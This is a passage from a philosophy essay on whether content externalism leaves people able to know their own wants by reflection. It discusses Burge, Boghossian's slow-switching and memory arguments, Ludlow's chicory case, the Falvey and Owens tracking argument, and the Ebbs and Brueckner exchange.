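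Christopher Peacocke asks whether this explanation is backwards. Critical reasoning may be able to use these judgements only because people are already entitled to them for some other reason. For passing thoughts, Burge has another reason to offer. On the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, he counts a self-verifying judgement as a reason for itself, so it is justified without relying on critical reasoning. Judgements about wants are not self-verifying, so their warrant has to come from entitlement, which makes Peacocke's question harder to answer for them. We may have to assume that the woman knows what she wants if we are to take her deliberation seriously, but that does not explain how she knows it. If she were usually wrong about her wishes, needing to be right would not make her judgements more accurate.

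### Judging that one wants something

To judge "I want water", Oscar has to have water in mind, just as he does when he judges that he is thinking about it, but he does not have to want any. A man who has just drunk his fill can understand the sentence, and if he came to believe it, that would not make him thirsty.

Boghossian makes this point in *Content and Self-Knowledge* with the judgement "I desire that writing require concentration", which a person could make without having that desire. The same is true of "I believe that writing requires concentration". Judgements about standing beliefs and desires therefore fall outside Burge's class, though Boghossian thinks people know about these states directly and with authority.

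Judgements about what a person fears or wants at the moment do not make themselves true either. Someone can judge "I fear that writing requires concentration" without fearing it, and Boghossian says the same of current desires. He explains in a note that people do not bring about sudden wants or momentary frights by judging that they have them. Entertaining a thought is different, since a person can do it at will and cannot help doing it while reporting it.

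Boghossian adds that a judgement about a thought no longer makes itself true once the thought is over. If Oscar thinks that water is wet and then judges "I just now thought that water is wet", the judgement does not contain the thought it is about, so it could be false. Boghossian regards this as the central case of self-knowledge, because people mostly have a thought first and notice it afterwards. Wishes usually follow this order too. Oscar wishes for water in the meeting, and a moment later he notices that he is wishing for a drink.

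Burge did not claim otherwise, and he later described self-verifying judgements as a small part of the self-knowledge for which people have special authority. He also came to recognise a weaker kind of self-verifying judgement. "I am now entertaining the thought that water is wet" cannot be false, but "I am hereby thinking that water is wet" can be false when it means that Oscar commits himself to the view, because he may think he is endorsing the view when he is not. Burge still counts this judgement as self-verifying because people normally make the commitment by making the judgement. Wanting lacks even this connection to judgement, since nobody comes to want water by judging "I hereby want some water".

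An unsettled want comes closest to being an exception. A diner hesitates between the soup and the fish, thinks "I want the soup", and from then on does want it. Boghossian mentions a similar view, that there may be no fact about whether a person is jealous until they judge that they are, though he doubts that this is true of jealousy. The diner's judgement may well settle what she wants, but only by causing the want, and a cause can fail to have its effect. She might think "I want the soup" and still feel a pang when the waiter writes it down.

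### Half of what one needs to know

In 1996 Bernecker stated the difficulty in general terms. To know that she believes something, a person must identify both the content and the attitude. Burge explains how she can know the content of her belief, but not how she can know that she believes it rather than doubts or expects it. Without that knowledge, Bernecker argued, she lacks privileged self-knowledge. In Oscar's case, containment would explain how he knows that what he wants is water, but not how he knows that he wants it.

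Kraay considers the suggestion that a judgement can include the attitude as well as the content. When someone reflects "I doubt that arugula is tasty", doubt is part of what she is thinking about, so perhaps her judgement includes the doubt too. Kraay replies that this confuses a whole with one of its parts. Her judgement repeats the content of her first thought, so the two are guaranteed to match in content. But the doubt is her stance toward that content, not part of it, and someone can judge that she takes a stance she does not take. If the reflection were infallible, Jim could not be wrong when he judges "I want to be chief executive".

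By 1998 Bernecker had stopped treating this as an objection. He proposed that the inclusion account was right and that privileged access to one's attitudes was a "Cartesian superstition" which we should give up in light of externalism. Kraay compares this to becoming a sceptic because one argument against scepticism has failed, and the comparison seems fair. Burge's account gives no reason to think that people lack special access to whether they want something, because it doesn't address the question. A referee suggested to Kraay that this omission is acceptable, since Burge only meant to show that externalism and self-knowledge are compatible, and one clear case is enough for that. Kraay accepts this but thinks the aim too modest, given how much else people seem to know about their own minds.

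Bernecker's division of the problem is too generous to Burge where wants are concerned. When Oscar judges "I am thinking that water is wet", his judgement contains the thought it reports, so the contents are certain to match. When he judges "I want water", his judgement contains a thought of water but not the want itself. So even the match between the liquid he thinks of and the liquid he wants needs further explanation.

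Many externalists would say that the same surroundings fix the content of both the want and the belief about it. Gibbons points out that the surroundings might fix the two contents separately, and then one could ask how Oscar knows, without investigating, that they match. Gibbons therefore prefers to say that the want itself fixes the content of the belief. His explanation works when a conscious want produces the belief, but it does not cover every belief people have about their wants. Gibbons imagines someone who reads Freud and comes to believe that he has a certain unconscious desire. Even if this person is right, the desire did not produce the belief, so nothing guarantees that the two agree in content. People also often learn of ordinary desires indirectly, from a friend's remark or from noticing what they keep putting off.

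### Wanting, wishing, craving and intending

On a hot afternoon Oscar might crave a swim, want one, wish for one, or intend to have one. The content could be the same each time. Containment gives him that content, but it doesn't help him tell which of the four attitudes he has.

A craving is the clearest case of something that judging cannot produce. Idle wishing looks closer to thinking, since there may be little more to it than dwelling on the swim with pleasure. But the pleasure has to be there, and a man can picture the swim in detail, judge that he is wishing for it, and be merely bored. (Wishing someone a happy birthday really is something one does by saying so. It also requires no particular feeling about the birthday.)

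Intending comes closest to Burge's model. Oscar can form an intention by deciding, and "I'll swim before supper" may be both the decision and his report of it. Bernecker notes that some philosophers, including Richard Moran, hold that taking oneself to have an intention helps determine which intention one has. Bernecker also describes the usual analysis of intending, which combines a desire for some result with a belief that one's action will bring it about. If that is right, a decision can create an intention only if it can create the desire. Perhaps it can, if "desire" covers any inclination to bring something about. A man who decides to go to the dentist has a desire to go in this thin sense, though he has not given himself any appetite for it. So Burge's account fits wants that resemble intentions better than it fits the wants people mean when they say that they wouldn't mind some water.

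One could reply that nobody needs to get the verb exactly right. Bernecker (2009) defends a relaxed standard for reports of past attitudes, which he extends to present ones. The reported attitude must be positive or negative as the original was, and it must have the same direction of fit. Attitudes like belief aim to match the world, while attitudes like desire aim to have the world match them. When people report an attitude without inference, they may also understate it but not exaggerate it. Someone who hated a thing may know that he disliked it, and someone who was deeply in love may know that she felt affection.

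By this standard Oscar can report his craving as a want. But wishing and wanting are both positive and both have desire's direction of fit, so only the rule against exaggeration stops Jim from reporting an idle wish to be chief executive as a desire. If he reaches the same conclusion by inference, that rule does not apply, and the two remaining requirements would allow the mistake. Bernecker's standard excludes the error that matters for beliefs, which is mistaking belief for doubt, but the errors that matter for wants are mostly between similar attitudes that are both positive or both negative.

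A person's surroundings may affect which attitude she has as well as its content. Gibbons observes that if someone wants the water to be boiling, her belief that she wants this takes the concepts of water and boiling from the want. She must have got the concept of wanting elsewhere, because her want is about water and not about wanting. People learn the word "want" from one another, as they learn "arthritis". If their community helps to fix what "arthritis" applies to, it may also help to fix what counts as wanting. Bernecker argued in 1996 that externalism exposes judgements about one's attitude to a kind of error that doesn't affect judgements about present content.

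Suppose that people around Jim use "want" only for states that incline a person to act and call the rest "wishes", while in another community, otherwise the same, "want" covers both. Jim enjoys the idea of being chief executive but would do nothing to become one. When he says "I want to be chief executive", he is wrong, while a duplicate of his in the other community would be right. If Jim moved there without noticing, his remark would eventually become true, though he would be no more ambitious than before. Oscar's move changed both his thought about water and his report of it, but Jim's changes only his report, so containment cannot ensure that the report matches the state it describes.

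I would give this little weight, because Jim could describe his state of mind accurately in other words, and ordinary speakers don't defer to experts on wanting as they defer to doctors about arthritis. Judging that one wants something does not make one want it, which is a simpler and stronger objection to the extension of Burge's reply and needs no assumptions about communities.

The claim about communities also differs from Timothy Williamson's externalism about attitudes, which Drayson, in *Extended minds and prime mental conditions*, describes as going beyond Putnam's and Burge's. Williamson treats knowing as a mental state in its own right. Since nobody can know what is false, whether someone knows something depends partly on how the world is. Wanting does not depend on the world in this way, because people can want something to be true even if it isn't and never will be.

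### A want older than the move

Reports about wants that have lasted for years are the hardest for Burge's account. The table compares these reports with the other two kinds of judgement, with *p* standing for any content.

| Judgement | What containment guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I am thinking that *p*" | The person is thinking that *p*, and the report has the same content as the thought | Whether they believe that *p*; whether they could tell *p* from its twin |
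| "I want *p*" | They have *p* in mind as they judge | Whether they want anything of the sort; whether what they want is *p* or its twin |
| "I have long wanted *p*" | They have *p* in mind as they judge | All of that, and whether they had the want earlier with the same content |

Suppose Oscar came to want to live near clean water when he was thirty and living on Earth. Two years later, the operative moved him to Twin Earth. Now, at forty-five, he tells an estate agent there, "I have long wanted to live near clean water."

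If the concept of twin water has replaced his concept of water, everything he now thinks with the word "water" is about twin water. He is right about what he wants today, assuming his desire has changed along with the concept. But he is wrong to say he has wanted it since he was thirty, because at thirty he wanted to live near water.

If Oscar has both concepts, what he says depends on where his report comes from. Gibbons distinguishes what people have stored in memory from what they infer from it. Someone may have their date of birth stored and infer the season from it so quickly that they never notice the step. Similarly, Oscar may have kept a belief from his Earth days that he wants to live near water. If he is now voicing that belief, it still has the content his old desire gave it, and he is right. Or he may have looked through the agent's photographs, been drawn to a house by a lake,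 and assumed that he had always wanted this. His report is then about twin water and is false of his younger self. Gibbons holds that a person cannot tell by introspection which has happened, since the inference need not be conscious.

Gibbons was discussing reports of past thoughts, which are over and cannot change, but a standing desire continues to affect what a person does. For thirteen years, Oscar's has led him to stop at lakes of XYZ and read advertisements for houses beside them. It may have become a desire for twin water, or it may still be a desire for water. There may also be no fact about which liquid it is for. An externalist who says that content depends on a state's history has to say how much of that history counts, and when a person has kept acting on a desire, neither the desire's origin nor its recent use obviously settles its content. I think the third description is the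 most natural, which would make "I have long wanted to live near clean water" neither quite true nor quite false.

Oscar's report fails even by Bernecker's relaxed standard. Bernecker allows a person to know a past attitude under a description that loses information, provided that the original content entails the one reported. Someone who once believed that Kennedy was assassinated can know that he believed Kennedy died of unnatural causes. But living near clean water does not entail living near clean twin water. By this rule, Oscar's old desire would support at most a vaguer report, such as that he has long wanted to live near something clean. The rule also fits desires badly. Bernecker accepts that the believer can also truly report having believed that Kennedy was assassinated or died of natural causes, but nobody who wanted a glass of water would accept that he had wanted a glass of water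 or a glass of petrol.

The case also challenges Burge's later work, which extends his account to standing states. Burge holds that authoritative self-knowledge is immune to brute errors, which *Burge on our privileged access to the external world* explains as mistakes that involve no fault in the person. Tricks of the light can deceive people whose eyes are working properly, but on Burge's view people go wrong about their own minds only when they misuse a capacity or it malfunctions. Oscar, talking to the estate agent, is attentive, sincere and in good health. If his report is nevertheless about the wrong liquid, it is hard to see what he has misused or what has malfunctioned.

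Burge can respond in two ways. He believes in a kind of memory that preserves a content together with the person's attitude to it, and if Oscar's report draws on that memory, it will be about water after all. If it doesn't, Burge could treat the mistake as he treats arguments that fail after a switch because a word's content changes between premises. Kraay reports that Burge calls these mistakes of memory, not of reasoning, and does not blame the person for them, because memory is one of the background conditions that reasoning needs to work properly. But that makes the immunity less impressive, because someone could cause such a memory failure by moving Oscar to another planet, and Oscar would have no more warning of it than of a visual illusion.

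## Whether one must rule out having been switched

Oscar's mistake with the estate agent depended on a secret operative and a second planet. Most people who hear the story will reply that nothing like it has happened to them, so it cannot show that they don't know what they want. The relevant-alternatives theory of knowledge provides an argument for this reply.

### Barns and façades

According to this theory, knowing something requires being able to rule out the relevant alternatives, not every imaginable one. The standard example comes from a 1976 paper by Alvin Goldman, which Mulnix discusses. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn from a short distance in good light, and knows that it is a barn. Now suppose that the district is full of façades that look like barns from the road, but Henry happens to stop in front of a real barn. His belief is still true and his eyesight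 is just as good, but he does not know that he is looking at a barn, because he would have believed the same thing in front of a façade. A façade would also fool him in ordinary countryside, but there are none nearby, so he does not have to rule them out to know that he sees a barn.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an alternative relevant. Mulnix asks whether Henry would still know if the façades were two miles away, and the theory gives no clear answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contextualists think relevance depends on the standards in force in a conversation. Looking out of the window is normally enough to know that it is raining, but not in a discussion with a sceptic who asks how you can tell that you aren't dreaming. On that view, a seminar on Twin Earth might make it wrong, while it lasts, to say that anyone knows what they want. Boghossian took relevance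 to depend on the person's actual surroundings, whether or not anybody has thought about them. The replies below mostly accept this.

Moya, in *Externalism, Inclusion, and Knowledge of Content*, sets out Ted Warfield's 1992 reply to Boghossian. In Boghossian's argument, wanting twin water is a relevant alternative to wanting water only if someone is really switching the person between the planets. The argument therefore shows only that a person does not know by introspection what he wants if he is being switched, and Boghossian gave no reason to believe that anybody is.

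Warfield holds that even a real case of switching would not prove incompatibilism. If a switched traveller did not know what he wanted, this would show that externalism is consistent with such ignorance, not that it implies it. Similarly, a man in a dark room shows that someone with good eyes can fail to see, not that everyone with good eyes does.

Moya thinks that even the possibility of such ignorance is disastrous. He argues that if people can be wrong about what they believe because they are wrong about the world, they cannot know what they believe until they know that their beliefs about the world are true. And they can hardly know that their beliefs are true before knowing what those beliefs are. But this argument assumes that people can know something only if they first know that the conditions their knowledge depends on are met, a principle Moya rejects earlier in the same paper.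 Henry can know that he sees a barn only if there are no façades nearby, but he does not have to check for façades first.

Sanford Goldberg's complaint that Warfield's reply gives up a Cartesian intuition is harder to answer. Descartes thought that even if an evil demon were deceiving him about everything outside his mind, he would still know what he was thinking. The same seems true of wants. If a demon replaced every glass of water with an illusion, Oscar would not get what he wanted, but it seems he would still know what that was. But if Oscar knows that he wants water only because nobody happens to be switching him, as Warfield's reply implies, his knowledge depends on his surroundings as much as Henry's knowledge of barns does.

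### Chicory and endive

Peter Ludlow answered Warfield in 1995 by arguing that switches are common and that the possibility of a switch can be relevant even to a person who has never undergone one. If fakes are frequent at coin shows, a collector who cannot recognise them does not know that the coin in front of her is genuine, even if this particular show has no fakes. Similarly, the possibility of a switch would be relevant if unnoticed switches happened often.

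Ludlow's example is Biff, who travels back and forth between the United States and Britain. Here "the American leaf" means the salad plant that Americans call "chicory" and Britons call "endive", and "the British leaf" means the one with those names reversed. (Ludlow paired "chicory" with "arugula", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, the word that really changes places with "chicory" is "endive".) Biff cannot tell the two plants apart by sight or taste. He does not know that the two countries use the words differently, and he would let any greengrocer correct him about what chicory is.

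When Biff orders chicory at home, he wants the American leaf and gets it. Then he moves to London, and in his first week he tells a waiter, "I want the chicory." A week is too short to change what he wants, so he still wants the American leaf, but the waiter brings him the British one and he eats it happily. Ten years later he has eaten the British leaf hundreds of times, bought it in British shops and discussed it with British friends, always calling it "chicory". Externalists who think that Oscar came to want twin water have similar reasons to think that Biff has come to want the British leaf. If so, the waiter now brings him what he wants. If Biff moves home, what he wants starts to change back. He never notices any change, and would say that he has liked the same leaf all his life.

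Biff's case is different from ordinary ambiguity. An American in London who says "I want chips" may get hot fried potatoes when she wanted the cold, crunchy kind. But she can clear up the ambiguity by asking herself whether she wanted something hot, since what she wanted was never in doubt. Biff has no such question to ask himself, because everything he associates with chicory fits both leaves equally well.

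Ludlow suggested that there is "a little of Biff in all of us", since everyone moves between groups that use words differently. How true this is depends on how many differences are like "chicory" and how many are like "chips". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions "pragmatism", which different philosophical circles use for different but similar doctrines. A student who wants to study pragmatism can often work out which doctrine she means by recalling what she thinks pragmatists hold, so many of these cases will be closer to "chips".

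Keith Butler offered a case that depends on the physical environment, in which a brand of cola has slightly different recipes in Europe and America and ordinary drinkers cannot taste the difference. He argued that someone who has lived in both places will have two concepts and won't know which one she is using. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* replies that a brand name applies to whatever the company makes under it, so both recipes count as the same cola and a rival's perfect copy would not. If that is right, a want for the brand has one content, and either recipe satisfies it.

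The same essay casts doubt on whether merely living in England would change what Biff means by "chicory". He is willing to accept correction from English people only because he does not know that they use the word differently. Moya develops this point with a case about a desire. A man longs for a three-carat diamond and finally buys one, but a thief replaces it with a piece of zircon that he cannot tell from the original. From then on, what he sees and calls his diamond is zircon. He still wants a diamond, though he no longer has one, and it would be absurd to say that he has gradually come to want a zircon.

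Moya then supposes that the theft happened just after the man had moved to an English-speaking country where "diamond" means zircon and "zircon" means diamond. If he learned of the difference in usage but not of the theft, he would tell his neighbours that he owned a wonderful "zircon", and would be dismayed when they told him it was a "diamond". Moya concludes that the man had deferred to his neighbours only because he assumed they used the word as people did at home and that, since they did not, his desire never changed.

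Biff in his first year would probably react in the same way. On learning about the two words, he would say he had been wanting endive. After ten years he might equally say that he likes what the British call chicory, since most of the chicory he remembers enjoying was the British leaf. The diamond owner set out to get a particular kind of thing and cares whether he has it, whereas a taste in salad has no such fixed standard and is still shaped by each meal. Moya's argument is therefore stronger for wants like the diamond owner's than for wants like Biff's. Moya also allows that someone who moves while still learning a word may end up with a concept that covers both things, in which case either leaf would satisfy the want.

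Ludlow's example is limited in two further ways. First, Sarah Sawyer, whom Mulnix quotes, suggests that if duplicates were commonplace, our words for kinds of thing might be purely descriptive. If shops everywhere sold both leaves under one name, "chicory" might just mean a bitter salad leaf of a certain look, and Biff would have only one want. Second, fakes give us reason to doubt only the things they resemble. A shopkeeper who knows that forged banknotes are circulating has no reason to test the pennies. Biff's travels make it relevant that he might want the other leaf, but not that he might want something other than water. Ludlow would need unnoticed switches across most of the vocabulary to threaten people's knowledge of their wants in general.

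### Warfield's answer to Ludlow

In 1997 Warfield replied that it does not matter how common switches are. To show that two doctrines are incompatible, one has to show that there is no possible world in which both are true, and Ludlow's evidence concerns only one world.

This is logically correct, but the one world in question is ours. Warfield's reply could be right even if nobody here knows by reflection what they want, as long as people could know it in some other possible world, perhaps one where dialects never diverged. Ludlow responded that compatibilists must concede if externalism and self-knowledge conflict in any nearby world. Mulnix agrees, arguing that alternatives relevant in nearby worlds can undermine people's justification in this one.

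Warfield and Ludlow answer different questions. Warfield asks whether externalism *rules out* armchair knowledge of one's mind, and he is right that common switches would not show that it does. Ludlow asks whether externalists can say that actual people have this knowledge. Anyone interested in people's authority about what they want needs an answer to Ludlow's question, and that answer depends on how people use words and how often they move between groups. Judging by the examples so far, a few people probably fail to know a few of their wants in this way.

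### A report that shifts with the thought

Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens defended externalism in 1994 without assuming that switches are rare. They distinguished knowing the content of a present thought from comparative knowledge, the ability to tell whether two thoughts have the same content. They accepted that a switched person lacks comparative knowledge, but argued that he still knows the content of each thought.

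They also argue that people lack comparative knowledge whether or not externalism is true. In one of their examples, a cook who does not know that "cilantro" and "coriander" are names for the same herb may want cilantro for one dish and coriander for another, and put both on her shopping list. If the two wants have the same content, she cannot tell this by reflection. Moya objects that the two wants may differ, because she believes different things about what she calls cilantro and what she calls coriander. In that case she is right to think that they differ, and the example does not show that she lacks comparative knowledge.

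*Deference and Self-Knowledge* gives a case that is harder to dismiss. Bert believes that he has arthritis in his thigh until his doctor tells him that people can't get it there, and he then says that he was wrong. Internalists typically say that before the correction he had a different concept, which covered ailments of the thigh, so his earlier belief was true. If they are right, Bert's concept changed without his noticing, although he stayed where he was. So internalists cannot treat the loss of comparative knowledge as a problem only for externalists.

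To show that plain knowledge of content survives, Falvey and Owens look at what a switched person would have believed if the alternative had been true, as Gibbons does with his decoy ducks. Here is their argument, applied to Oscar after his years on Twin Earth:

1. A person's belief is not knowledge if they would still have held it had a relevant alternative been true instead.
2. Oscar believes that he is thinking about twin water, and the relevant alternative is that he is thinking about water.
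3. If he had been thinking about water, his report of his thought would have been about water too.
4. So he would not have believed that he was thinking about twin water.
5. So the relevant alternative does not stop him from knowing what he is thinking about.

Line 1 explains well why Henry does not know about the barn. But a belief can pass this test and still not be knowledge for another reason, so the argument removes one obstacle without proving that Oscar knows. The argument also depends on a particular reading of "ruling out" an alternative. Ruling out an alternative could instead require that a person's evidence be incompatible with it, or that the person be able to tell the two situations apart. Oscar meets neither requirement.

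Gallegos reports Morvarid's counterexamples to these stricter tests. In one, Oscar's neighbours Judy and Trudy are identical twins, and he sees Judy sitting on a chair. His evidence fits Trudy equally well, but he surely knows that *she*, the woman in front of him, is sitting there. In another, he decides to call whoever is on the chair "Sara". He then knows that if there is a girl on the chair, she is Sara, although he could not tell this situation from one with Trudy on the chair. In *The Epistemological Bases of the Slow Switching Argument*, Morvarid concludes that the slow-switching argument "never gets off the ground". The examples show that the tests are too strict for some knowledge. But Oscar's knowledge in them is limited, since he could not say which twin he had seen. If his knowledge of his wants is of the same kind, he knows that he wants *this*, or what he calls "water", without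 being able to tell it from its twin.

Both sides accept line 2, since Boghossian stipulated that the switches really happen. The argument depends mostly on line 3. Falvey and Owens support it by saying that a person's surroundings fix the content of the report as well as the content of the thought. They say that Susan, the traveller in their own example, could not even form the belief on Twin Earth that her thought was about water. This is right if the new concept has replaced the old one. But if Oscar has both concepts, he can form either belief, and his surroundings alone do not settle which. This is not a problem for a passing thought, because a self-verifying judgement contains the thought it reports. Line 4 then follows from line 3, and line 5 follows if the test in line 1 is the only one Oscar has to pass.

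If we replace "thinking about" with "wanting", line 3 becomes the claim that if Oscar had wanted water, he would have reported wanting water. A judgement about a want does not contain the want, so this claim needs other support. Gibbons supports it for conscious wants, which he thinks produce the report and give it its content. So when Biff feels like chicory at lunch and says so, his report would have been different if he had felt like the other leaf.

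Standing desires are more difficult. Suppose Biff has planned since his youth to grow chicory when he retires. After ten years in London, he looks at the photographs in a British seed catalogue and says, "I want to grow chicory." The photographs prompt his report, which is about the British leaf. Suppose his old desire has become a desire for the British leaf, so his report is true. If it had remained a desire for the American leaf, the photographs would have prompted the same report, and it would have been false. Line 3 therefore fails. Biff is right about what he wants only by luck, as Henry is when he happens to stop at a real barn.

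The tracking argument also does not address the relevant alternative that Biff does not want chicory at all. If he had lost his taste for it last year, he might still order it from habit and believe that he wanted it. People who have never left home make this mistake too, so it is no objection to externalism. But it means that for wants, even where line 3 holds, the argument establishes at most that if Biff wants a leaf, he is right about which one.

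T. Parent, in *Externalism and “knowing what” one thinks* (2015), argues that accounts like Burge's show only that a person can know by introspection that she is thinking that "water is wet", with the quotation marks left in, and not that she knows *what* she is thinking. Parent also holds that whether someone counts as knowing what they think depends on the purpose at hand. This view fits wants well. For the purpose of ordering lunch in London, Biff knows what he wants, since saying "chicory" will get it for him. But he does not know which leaf he wants, and he would need to know that if he asked his brother in America to post him chicory seed.

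### The person who has been told

In Goldberg's version of the slow-switching argument, Oscar has learned that the operative moved him several times, but not when. He does not know which planet he is on now, so he cannot tell by reflection which liquid he wants when he says "I want water".

Goldberg's argument relies on the principle that if someone recognises more than one relevant interpretation of what they say or believe, and has no basis for deciding between them, then they do not know its content. This explains why the American who wants chips is better off than Oscar. She can see that her word has two interpretations, but she has a basis for deciding between them.

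Anthony Brueckner replies that Oscar lacks only comparative knowledge, which many compatibilists had already given up. Oscar cannot say whether he wants water rather than twin water, but he may still know what he is thinking when he thinks of what he wants as "water". Goldberg answers that this case is special because both interpretations are relevant and Oscar knows that they are, so even the relevant-alternatives theory requires him to rule one out.

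The tracking argument seems to support Brueckner, because learning about the switches does not change the way Oscar's reports follow his thoughts. If tracking were all that mattered, he would know as much as he did before. But people can also lose knowledge by learning something new. If a farmer tells Henry that many of the barns in the district are façades, Henry should stop being sure about the one in front of him, even if the farmer is wrong. So Goldberg is probably right that Oscar no longer knows what he wants in the sense that matters to him. Goldberg accepts that the case does not show that externalism and armchair knowledge are incompatible in general.

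Real people are seldom in Oscar's position. If Biff finds out about the two words, he can decide which one he is using from what he already knows about which country he is in and how long he has been there. He needs no new investigation, although his answer is not armchair knowledge, because it draws on facts about his surroundings. He can also describe what he wants without using the word. He can ask for the salad he had on Tuesday, or say that he misses the one his mother made. The waiter can tell from either description what would satisfy him, although neither reveals what he wanted when he simply thought "I want some chicory".

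### Whether the sceptic can state the argument

Gary Ebbs objects that anyone who uses the slow-switching argument to doubt all self-knowledge undermines their own argument. A sceptic of this kind thinks that nobody can know from the armchair what they think or want, and must include himself. So he has to accept three claims:

1. If I am on Earth, my words "I want water" express a want for water.
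2. If I am on Twin Earth, my words "I want water" express a want for twin water.
3. I cannot know from the armchair which of these wants my words express.

The word "water" appears twice in claim 1, once inside quotation marks and once outside. According to claim 3, the sceptic does not know what he means by this word. He therefore does not know what claim 1 means, and Ebbs argues that the sceptic cannot be justified in accepting it.

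Brueckner first answered that the sceptic can see that claim 1 is true without knowing exactly what it says. The word "water" appears both inside and outside the claim's quotation marks, so the two occurrences will match whatever the word means. Ebbs replied by describing a "weird world" where lakes hold H2O and "water" refers to H2O, but "Earth" is the name of Twin Earth. Someone who uttered claim 1 there would be saying, falsely, that if he is on Twin Earth, his words express a want for H2O. The sceptic cannot tell without empirical investigation that he is not in that world.

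Brueckner then offered a dilemma. If the sceptic's words express what he thinks they express, claim 1 is true and the original argument stands. If they do not, he has a false belief about the content of his own thought, and so does not know that content. Either way, self-knowledge is threatened. Ebbs pointed out that the sceptic had admitted that claim 1 might be false, and so could no longer present the original argument as sound. Brueckner replied that the dilemma could take its place.

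In *Debating Self-Knowledge* (2012), written with Brueckner, Ebbs asks what reason the sceptic still has for accepting claim 3. The sceptic's reason was that "water" might express something other than what it expresses on Earth, but that reason assumes claim 1. The objection also applies to Brueckner's dilemma, because the original argument needs claim 3. Ebbs therefore has the stronger position, at least against a sceptic who doubts his own words.

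That does not help Oscar or Biff, because other people can describe their ignorance without casting doubt on themselves. The operative can say that Oscar now wants twin water and cannot tell this by reflection. A greengrocer who has worked in both countries can say something similar about Biff.

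## Remembering past wants and reasoning from them

The operative remembers what Oscar wanted before the move, but Oscar may not be able to, even with an excellent memory. Boghossian argued from this inability that Oscar had never known what he wanted.

### The memory argument

The argument rests on what Boghossian called a platitude. As *Deference and Self-Knowledge* quotes him, there are only two explanations of why someone does not know today what he was thinking yesterday: he has forgotten, or he never knew. Peter Ludlow set the argument out in numbered steps, with P standing for whatever the person is supposed to have known:

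1. If Oscar forgets nothing, then whatever he knew before the move he still knows afterwards.
2. Oscar forgot nothing.
3. Oscar does not know after the move that P.
4. So Oscar did not know before the move that P.

In Boghossian's argument, P was a fact about what someone was thinking, and he concluded that Burge's self-verifying judgements are not knowledge. In a version about wants, P must specify a time. If P were "I want water", Oscar could stop knowing it just because he had a drink and no longer wanted water. Let P be that Oscar wanted water on the evening before the move, when he came in thirsty from the garden. Years later he remembers the heat, the tap and the glass. But if the concept of twin water has replaced his concept of water, as Boghossian assumed in his argument, Oscar can no longer think that he wanted water. When he says "I wanted water that evening", he is talking about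 twin water. So he does not know P, although his memory is as good as anyone's, and the platitude implies that he never knew it.

The argument is harder to resist for wants than for passing thoughts, because Burge's self-verifying judgements do not cover wants. So a compatibilist has to find a fault in the argument itself to show that Oscar once knew what he wanted.

### Whether old memories take on new contents

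Ludlow denies step 1. He thinks a consistent externalist must treat memories like other thoughts, so that what a memory is about depends on the surroundings in which the person recalls it. On this view, the move to Twin Earth did not damage Oscar's memory of the evening, but when he recalls it there, it is about twin water. Oscar has therefore lost some knowledge without forgetting anything.

Michael Tye supported this view of memory with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts to Oscar. Some years after the move, Oscar says that water is the only thing he drinks now, but that long ago he drank water fortified with gin. Since he is comparing his habits, "water" should mean the same liquid both times, and that liquid should be twin water, because that is what he drinks now. Heal answered that one could equally start from the drink he remembers and conclude that both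 uses are about water.

Frank Hofmann objected in 1995 that on Ludlow's view a switch gives people false memories. Oscar did not want twin water that evening, so a memory of having wanted it is false. Hofmann wrote that memory would be "an empty, absurd faculty" if it could not bring back the thoughts a person once had.

Ludlow answered that no single memory turns from true to false, because a new memory with a different content replaces the old one. He also held that the function of memory is to supply information about the past that is useful in present conditions, not to record old contents. If Oscar learned on Earth that people can drown in water, it is good that he now recalls that people can drown in twin water, which is just as dangerous.

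Kraay points out that examples of this kind avoid the difficulty. The lesson about drowning is about a liquid, and it is true of both water and twin water. But a memory of one's own past thought is about oneself, and Oscar was not thinking about twin water when he lived on Earth. By 1999 Ludlow had accepted that a switched person's beliefs about their earlier dealings with water are literally false, but he defended them as useful.

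A memory of a want is also a memory about oneself, so if its content shifts, it becomes false. How useful it remains depends on the want. Suppose Oscar recalls that wine used to give him headaches and that he always wanted water with his supper. The shifted memory will still lead him to order the right drink. But suppose he recalls wanting to taste the water from his village spring once more before he died. If he now remembers this as wanting twin water, he might go to the matching spring on Twin Earth, which he never drank from as a child. Ludlow's defence therefore works best for wants that any liquid with the role of water would have satisfied equally well. Those are also the wants for which it was least plausible to claim that XYZ would not satisfy them.

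Kraay concedes that Ludlow's later position refutes step 1. But he thinks the position has an unacceptable consequence, which is that nobody could remember anything that involved a concept they had lost.

### Forgetting, and losing knowledge in other ways

Anthony Brueckner replied that Boghossian was not entitled to stipulate that Oscar forgets nothing. If Oscar tries to recall what he wanted and thinks of the wrong liquid, he has failed to remember something he once knew, which Brueckner counted as forgetting. Tye made a similar reply.

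Kraay disagrees with calling Oscar's loss "forgetting". A patient who loses much of her past in a botched brain operation has not merely forgotten it, and we would not blame her as we might someone who forgot an appointment. Oscar's loss is more like hers, since it comes from something someone else did to him.

The disagreement matters less than it seems to. In *Externalism and the memory argument*, Nagasawa (2002) holds that the argument equivocates on "forgetting". It might do so because steps 1 and 2 are not both true on either of two meanings of the word. If forgetting means that a person's memory has failed, Oscar forgot nothing, but people can lose knowledge without forgetting. If forgetting means no longer being able to recall what one knew, people who forget nothing do keep their knowledge, but Oscar has forgotten. Lecture notes from MIT (2005) make the same point more briefly, that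 Oscar loses some information "whether or not it's 'forgetting'".

Brueckner also argued that people can lose knowledge without their memory failing. Suppose Henry knows that there is at least one barn in the countryside around him, and then drives into the district full of façades. He still believes it, and it is still true, but he may no longer know it. Brueckner thinks that a switch can destroy knowledge in the same way. Suppose the operative moves Oscar back to Earth for long enough that he regains his old concept. When he now says "I wanted water that evening", he is right, and he says it partly because of the evening in the garden. Brueckner counts this as a memory but not as knowledge, because after so many moves the possibility that Oscar wanted the other liquid is a relevant alternative. A defender of Boghossian might stipulate that Oscar meets every condition for knowing something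 by memory. Brueckner would reply that nobody who has been switched can meet them all.

Kraay objects that this makes memory a matter of luck, since Oscar remembers only because the operative happened to bring him back. The objection is fair against Brueckner's account of memory, but it does not help Boghossian. When Oscar came in from the garden, nobody had moved him yet. What the operative did later may explain why Oscar does not know *now* what he wanted then, but it gives no reason to think he did not know it at the time.

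### Whether memory keeps the old content

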